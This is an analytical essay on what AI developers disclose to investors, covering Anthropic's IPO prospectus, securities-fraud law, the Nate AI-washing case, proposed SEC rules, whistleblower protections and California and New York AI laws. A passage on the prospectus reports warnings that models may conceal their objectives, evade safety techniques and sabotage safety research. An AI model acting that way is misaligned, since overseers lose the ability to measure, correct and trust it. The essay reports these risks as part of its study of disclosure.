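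Even perfectly informed trustees would govern only one company. *Can Socially-Minded Governance Control the AGI Beast?* models funders who will accept lower profits to get safe AI. The organisation they create can't minimise the harm from unrestricted products that profit-seeking competitors release. The model assumes that such competitors exist and can build those products, which fairly describes the industry today. The trust could still prevent harm that Anthropic itself would have caused.

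### What shareholders could do with better information

The prospectus warns that Class A holders generally can't change the result of a vote "regardless of how they vote", so better information would rarely help them steer the company. One exception is when most of the founders can't agree how to use their special share, because its votes then follow the split among the Class A shares. Seven founders can't tie on a yes-or-no vote, but if one left, the other six could, and ordinary shareholders might then decide a takeover or the election of a director. The special share also disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust would go on choosing most of the board.

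Few shareholders would pay to prepare for such a vote. By Lichtenberg's figures, Anthropic has about 17 billion shares, worth roughly $1.4 trillion at the offering price. Suppose a $1 million expert review would lead to a better decision and add $1 billion to the company's value. An investor with $10 million of shares would gain only about $7,000, and so would not commission it. Aghion and Tirole describe the same problem when several owners share a project's returns. Each relies on the others to investigate, and the developer gains real authority, unless investigating gets harder so quickly that many people looking a little can learn more than one person looking hard.

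Shareholders can also refuse to buy more shares. That threat works best when a company is short of money, but Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion before the share sale. He also puts its commitments to buy computing at about $800 billion, so it may well need investors again. Amazon and Google have more immediate leverage, even though they have no votes, because they supply some of that computing and employ people who could understand METR's evidence. However, Anthropic has a good reason not to show that evidence to Google, because the two companies compete.

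Everyone else uses better information mainly to decide whether to buy or sell. An investor who learns that progress is slower than the market believes can trade on that without persuading the founders, the trustees or any other shareholder, and keeps the whole gain. So investors have a much stronger incentive to find out how the research is going than to do anything about it.

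## What the law makes developers tell investors

Investors who trade on research progress must rely mostly on what the company publishes. American securities law punishes companies that mislead investors and requires those that sell shares to the public to disclose a great deal, but it still leaves them considerable freedom to keep quiet about research.

### When a research result is material

Most of these duties cover only material information. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court called a fact material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its size. The shareholders in that case had sold too cheaply after their company falsely denied merger talks, so the law covers hidden good news as well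 as bad.

Whether a finding is material depends heavily on the company's size. Suppose the $1 billion project from earlier belongs to a firm worth $200 million. A good result raises the value of continuing from $50 million to $150 million, and almost any shareholder would want to know. The same result at Anthropic, which was worth about $1.4 trillion at its offering price, would change the company's value by less than a hundredth of one per cent. A very large developer may therefore not have to tell its investors about most individual findings. But a 5 per cent chance of a result that would halve Anthropic's value is an expected loss of $35 billion, which is probably material.

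A developer can't dismiss a result as immaterial just because it isn't statistically significant. Zicam, a cold remedy, made up about 70 per cent of Matrixx Initiatives' sales. Doctors had reported that some patients lost their sense of smell after using it, and the company told investors that the alleged link was unfounded. When investors sued, Matrixx argued that a handful of cases proved nothing. The Supreme Court let the lawsuit go ahead in 2011, because a reasonable investor may care about evidence that a scientist would call inconclusive. This matters to funders of frontier research because most findings there are inconclusive.

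### False statements, half-truths and praise

The SEC's general antifraud rule, Rule 10b-5, applies to every sale of shares, private or public. It forbids making untrue statements of material fact or leaving out a material fact when the omission makes what the company did say misleading. A company violates the rule only if it acted knowingly or, in most courts, recklessly.

If none of the battery team's cells has survived more than 600 charges, "our cells last 1,000 charges" is false. If one cell in twenty reached 1,000, "we have built a cell that lasts 1,000 charges" is true but probably a half-truth, because an investor will assume the others are similar. A company that publishes the best of 27 benchmark scores as if it were typical runs the same legal risk if the difference is large enough to matter.

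A vague claim such as "Our battery will change the world" is legally safer than a specific one. Courts call such praise puffery and usually dismiss lawsuits over it, on the theory that no reasonable investor relies on it. The receivers in Jin and colleagues' disclosure game were less sceptical than this theory assumes, and Perón certainly was too. Courts expect investors to discount enthusiasm, but non-experts may have little else to go on.

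The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion is not a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong, but it can still mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. A company that says "We believe the cells will reach 1,000 charges" could mislead investors if it doesn't disclose that its own battery chemist examined the cells and disagreed, though one dissenter among many wouldn't normally be enough.

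Congress gave forecasts extra protection in 1995. An investor who sues over a forecast will lose if the company labelled it as one and attached meaningful warnings, or if the investor cannot show that the speaker knew it was false. The protection does not cover initial public offerings or companies that do not yet file public reports. Courts may still excuse a forecast in an offering if specific warnings surround it, but the company's defence is weaker. A warning about the future does not excuse a false claim about the present, such as how many charges a battery's cells have already survived.

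### Macquarie and the safety of saying nothing

In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a rule that would sharply limit the sulphur in ships' fuel from 2020. Macquarie Infrastructure, which owned a business that stored high-sulphur fuel oil, did not discuss the rule in its public filings. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because demand for this oil had dropped, and its shares fell by about 41 per cent.

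Moab Partners, an investor, sued Macquarie. SEC rules require companies to discuss known trends that are likely to affect their results, and Moab argued that leaving out a required item was itself deceptive. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that investors cannot sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over a pure omission, meaning silence that does not make a statement misleading. Justice Sotomayor illustrated the distinction with a child who ate a whole cake. Saying nothing about it is a pure omission, while admitting only to having had dessert is a misleading half-truth.

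If the battery company's annual report mentions "steady gains in cell life" but omits that the cells stopped improving in March, investors can use this rule to sue. They can't if the report never mentions how long the cells last. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company not to discuss cell life at all. This gives developers one more innocent reason for silence, so a funder can infer less from it.

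The ruling does not stop the SEC from punishing a company for leaving out a required item, and the Court did not decide whether silence could count as part of a wider fraudulent scheme. Officers still may not trade on undisclosed material information. The Court also contrasted Rule 10b-5 with Section 11 of the Securities Act, which does let investors sue over required facts missing from the documents for a public offering.

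### Private money and public money

Until 2026 the leading AI start-ups raised their money privately. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) explains how they could grow so large without public reports. An exemption called Regulation D lets a company raise unlimited sums from accredited investors, who qualify mainly by income or wealth. A company with too many shareholders must start reporting publicly, but the JOBS Act of 2012 raised the limit from 500 shareholders to either 2,000 in total or 500 who are not accredited. Staff who received shares as pay don't count, and a fund that pools many people's money can count as a single shareholder.

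The law assumes that rich investors can look after themselves. Wealth gives an investor the bargaining power to demand access, but not the ability to interpret a training run.

| | Private sale to accredited investors | Initial public offering | Listed company afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies and half-truths | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Required disclosures | None in general | A full prospectus | Annual, quarterly and event reports |
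| Investor lawsuit over a required fact left out | Only if a contract required it | Yes, without proving intent | Not under the rule in *Macquarie*, though the SEC can act |
| 1995 protection for forecasts | No | No | Yes, in private lawsuits |

Section 11 also makes the banks that sell the shares liable unless they investigated with reasonable care, so the banks have reason to hire technical experts. An investor benefits if the bank insists on correcting the prospectus, but doesn't normally see the experts' report.

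### The purchasing assistants at Nate

Nate was a private company whose founder, Albert Saniger, faces criminal and civil charges over what he told investors. The company promised that its app would let shoppers "skip the checkout". A shopper could tap once to buy a pair of trainers from any shopping site, and Nate's AI would supposedly choose the size, enter the address and card details, and complete the purchase.

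The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that hundreds of contractors at a call centre in the Philippines typed in the orders. Saniger had bought AI technology from another firm and hired data scientists to develop it, but it never completed purchases consistently. According to the indictment, the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent" while Saniger was telling investors that people stepped in only for "edge cases". In the autumn of 2021, before the holiday rush, he allegedly had engineers build simple bots to handle some orders, after telling investors that Nate did not use bots.

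Nate had a dashboard that displayed its automation rate. Prosecutors say Saniger restricted access to it and told staff to keep the rate secret, explaining that it was a trade secret. A rival could have learned very little from the rate, because it does not show how the system works. Investors needed only access to the rate, not expertise, to understand it, and they could have made their funding conditional on seeing it. They could also have asked for a list of everyone the company paid, which would have included hundreds of "purchasing assistants" that a business with automated purchasing would have little reason to employ.

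The SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025) puts the money raised at more than $42 million between spring 2019 and December 2022. The SEC's civil complaint alleges that Nate completed fewer transactions than Saniger claimed. The agency wants him to repay his gains with interest, pay penalties and be banned from running public companies. He also faces one criminal charge of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison.

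Both cases began in April 2025, about three years after The Information reported in 2022 that Nate was using human labour instead of AI (Fortune, 2025). In the latest reported step, in December 2025, Saniger pleaded not guilty and a court released him on a $250,000 bond that lets him live in Spain, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). No court has yet tested the allegations at trial.

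Lawyers call false claims of this kind "AI washing". Debevoise's *The SEC and DOJ Signal Continued Focus on AI Washing* (2025) describes the Nate cases as the first under the new Trump administration and a sign that the authorities will also pursue such claims in private fundraising. The law firm Weil lists earlier cases against two investment advisers, the chief executive of MoviePass, and Presto Automation, which sold speech recognition. Penalties have varied widely. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Evolution of AI Washing Enforcement* contrasts Nate with a settlement four months earlier, in which the SEC alleged that similar conduct was only negligent and imposed no fine.

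If the allegations are true, Nate is an easy legal case, because Saniger made a factual claim about the present that his own dashboard contradicted. Prosecutors would find it much harder to show that an AI laboratory had lied about how close it was to automating its research, because no dashboard measures how close it is.

### What Anthropic told its shareholders

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus to the SEC on 1 June 2026 and published the document on 26 October. Regulators could review drafts for nearly five months before publication, and the public then had a little over three weeks to read the prospectus before Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November. The SEC's staff check whether a prospectus covers what the rules require, but they don't repeat the company's experiments. Anthropic had to state on the cover that no regulator had "passed upon the accuracy or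 adequacy of this prospectus".

Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). One warning is that models could improve too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place.

Other warnings concern the research itself. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's statement that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". A model with the wrong aims could undermine that work or introduce flaws into the next model. Anthropic also warns that models have become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that it may become less able to measure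 how well they are aligned. Zinner quotes a related warning that the company may "lose visibility" into parts of its own operations. Shareholders would then depend on developers who could not fully see the research themselves.

Anthropic had published more specific figures three days after submitting its draft. In a blog post reported by Fortune (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that Claude was producing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. An investor could easily misread these figures, because more code doesn't necessarily mean better research, and METR later put the acceleration in the models themselves at only about twofold.

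Nolan says the prospectus contains "perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures" from any company about to list. Mowshowitz thinks it plays down the danger considerably, mentions existential risk only briefly, and treats aligning AI as a fairly ordinary problem. Both views are reasonable. Few companies warn shareholders about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but that phrase doesn't indicate how likely those risks are, whereas the chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 per cent.

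Mowshowitz also argues that Anthropic's core business plan is to automate AI research, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. If that is right, the pace of that automation is about as material as anything in the prospectus, even to an investor with no interest in existential risk.

Anthropic had a legal reason to add, in its first amendment, that it had already missed an acceleration once. In a 2023 case against Facebook, an appeal court ruled that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already occurred. When Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met its threshold, it also deleted the sentence "We have not designated any of our current models as exceeding this threshold". Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic might have told the public anyway, since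 it had promised to publish more on the subject soon, but the coming share sale gave it a strong legal reason not to wait.

A company can meet the threshold for automated research either by doubling the pace of progress or by building a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold on pace. In its technical description of Claude Mythos 5.2, it wrote that the model did not seem close to replacing its staff. A shareholder who heard only that Anthropic had met its threshold might well have assumed that the model was close to doing so.

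The financial disclosures are far more precise. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, cites the first amendment to the filing, which reported third-quarter revenue of $16,956 million, up from $11,555 million in the second quarter. The amendment also lists about $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The original filing had left out the third quarter, and some people accused Anthropic of hiding it. Mowshowitz replied that 26 days was too short to prepare full results, and correctly predicted that they would appear in the next amendment.

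Accounting rules set how to calculate revenue and when to report it. No comparable rules exist for research progress, so Anthropic could disclose that it expected a doubling without giving the forecasts behind it. The law may even discourage detail, because the 1995 protection does not cover offerings. A specific forecast that proved wrong could have exposed Anthropic to lawsuits from everyone who bought the shares, while a vague one carried less risk.

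### A proposal for AI disclosure rules

Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to treat AI somewhat as it has treated cyberattacks since 2023. A listed company must report a material attack within four business days on Form 8-K, which companies use for important news between regular reports. It must also describe in its annual report how it manages the risk. They propose five steps:

1. The SEC would issue guidance on which AI events and risks are material.
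2. Form 8-K would get an item for AI incidents, such as a model that misprices loans or a sudden loss of access to another company's model.
3. Annual reports would get a section on how the company uses AI, who oversees it and which suppliers it depends on.
4. The SEC would keep prosecuting false claims.
5. Congress would undo much of the 2012 law. Regulators would count the people behind each pooled fund, and a company would have to report publicly after raising, for example, $1 billion privately or reaching 250 shareholders.

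To show that current rules leave a gap, researchers collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings made by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. GPT-5 nano, a small AI model, classified the tone of those with enough text, rating 4,952 as positive, 1,367 as negative and 1,121 as neutral. Most of the filings concerned deals and financial results, and few mentioned safety. Companies often used a voluntary catch-all item, which suggests they were unsure where AI news belonged. The largest technology companies made few of the filings, with 14 from Amazon, 12 from Meta and 10 from Microsoft.

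These figures cover only what companies chose to announce, so a company that had no AI incidents would look the same as one that hid several. Companies also use 8-Ks to announce partnerships and contracts, so a two-thirds positive share might be normal for many subjects, and Strauss and colleagues don't compare these filings with ones that don't involve AI. Their court evidence is also weaker than they suggest. They describe shareholder lawsuits over AI claims as rising almost exponentially, but the counts are 7 in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 in part of 2025.

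For a funder who wants to know how research is going, the larger problem with the proposed 8-K item is what would trigger a report. Strauss and colleagues deliberately based the trigger on effects on operations, customers or finances rather than on technical capabilities, because investors and courts understand those effects. A research finding earns nothing by itself, so it would seldom qualify. If a laboratory learned that its main approach would not work, and its sales fell two years later, it might have nothing to report until the sales fell.

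The fifth step might help investors in AI laboratories more than the other four. Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, in 2019, was $1 billion. If a cap of that size had applied to such deals, OpenAI might have had to report publicly before ChatGPT existed. Anthropic has since gone public by choice.

One objection to any such rule is that it would give away secrets. In the earlier example where proving a project's worth cost 10, developers with projects worth less than 20 kept quiet. A duty to disclose would make them all pay the 10, even those whose projects are worth less than that. The cyberattack rule deals with part of this problem, since a company must describe the attack and its likely effects but can leave out technical details that would hamper its response. An AI company could similarly report that an approach had failed without explaining what it had tried, though even that hint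 could save a rival a year's work.

The other objection is that investors already get more than they can read. In *TSC* the Supreme Court worried that managers afraid of lawsuits would bury shareholders "in an avalanche of trivial information". *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts Anthropic's risk factors at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's when it went public. Reading Anthropic's at 240 words a minute would take almost five hours, and a reader with no expertise would still struggle to tell which warnings were routine.

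This objection is weaker than it looks, because most shareholders don't have to read the filings themselves. If enough analysts do, the share price will reflect what they find. Some of the most useful information takes no expertise to spot. Anyone with software that compares documents could have found the sentence that Anthropic deleted on 10 November. Strauss and colleagues suggest standard electronic labels for AI disclosures, which would make it easier to compare filings across companies as well as over time, though investors still couldn't use them to find information that a company never wrote down.

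### What employees may say

Employees often know about a problem long before it appears in a filing, and many can judge how serious it is. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused to sign or broke the promise could lose equity they had already earned. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign and expected to lose equity that the New York Times valued at about $1.7 million. After Kelsey Piper reported the terms in Vox, OpenAI removed them and released former employees from them. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's equity.

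Such agreements also make silence less informative to investors. Suppose ten people leave a laboratory with serious doubts about its research, and each would normally have a 30 per cent chance of saying so in public. All ten would then stay quiet about 3 per cent of the time, so an investor who hears nothing can be fairly confident that there are not ten such people. If the agreement cuts each person's chance of speaking to 2 per cent, all ten will stay quiet 82 per cent of the time, and the investor can infer almost nothing from their silence.

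In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements with its staff. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any reward for doing so. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures. An SEC rule forbids anyone, including private companies, to obstruct people who want to report possible securities violations to the commission. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy technology firm, $225,000 because its exit agreements required staff to give up whistleblower rewards.

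These protections mainly cover reports to officials. The SEC pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million, so an engineer at a company like Nate could have had a good reason to contact it. But the SEC keeps tips confidential, and investors usually hear nothing unless it brings a case or the company corrects its statements. An engineer who instead gave an investor confidential test results might break an employment contract, and an investor who traded on them might break insider trading law.

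California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives further protection to employees at frontier AI developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The act does not protect reports to investors or journalists. It also wouldn't cover someone in Woodruff's position, who complained that colleagues had oversold their progress, unless the overselling concealed a catastrophic risk. That employee would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

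Large developers must run an anonymous channel for reporting safety concerns and brief their officers and directors on it every quarter. A venture investor on the board would therefore hear about these concerns, but as a director would have to keep most of what they heard confidential.

### Which state duties help a funder

SB 53 also requires developers to publish some information and send some to officials. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes similar duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

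| Duty | Who gets the information | Use to a funder |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (both states) | Everyone | Shows which capabilities the company treats as thresholds |
| Publish a report with each new frontier model (California) | Everyone | Summarises risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played |
| Summarise catastrophic risks from using models internally, normally every three months (California) | The state's emergency office | None directly |
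| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York) | State officials | None directly, though California will publish anonymised summaries |

The frameworks are probably the most useful to a funder, because the company commits to a definition in advance. An investor can read one, ask every quarter whether the company has met a threshold, and compare the answers. Without a published threshold, nobody would have noticed the difference between "not yet by a factor of 2" and a private estimate of just below 2.

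SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Only the attorney general can enforce this, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company with quarterly revenue of $17 billion. Shareholders who lost money because of the same statement could still sue under federal law, where damages can be far larger.

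Developers may remove trade secrets from what they publish, but SB 53 requires them to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can. The quarterly summaries on internal use are the documents most likely to cover models that nobody outside the company has seen. California exempts these summaries from its public records law, so an investor has to ask the developer for a copy.
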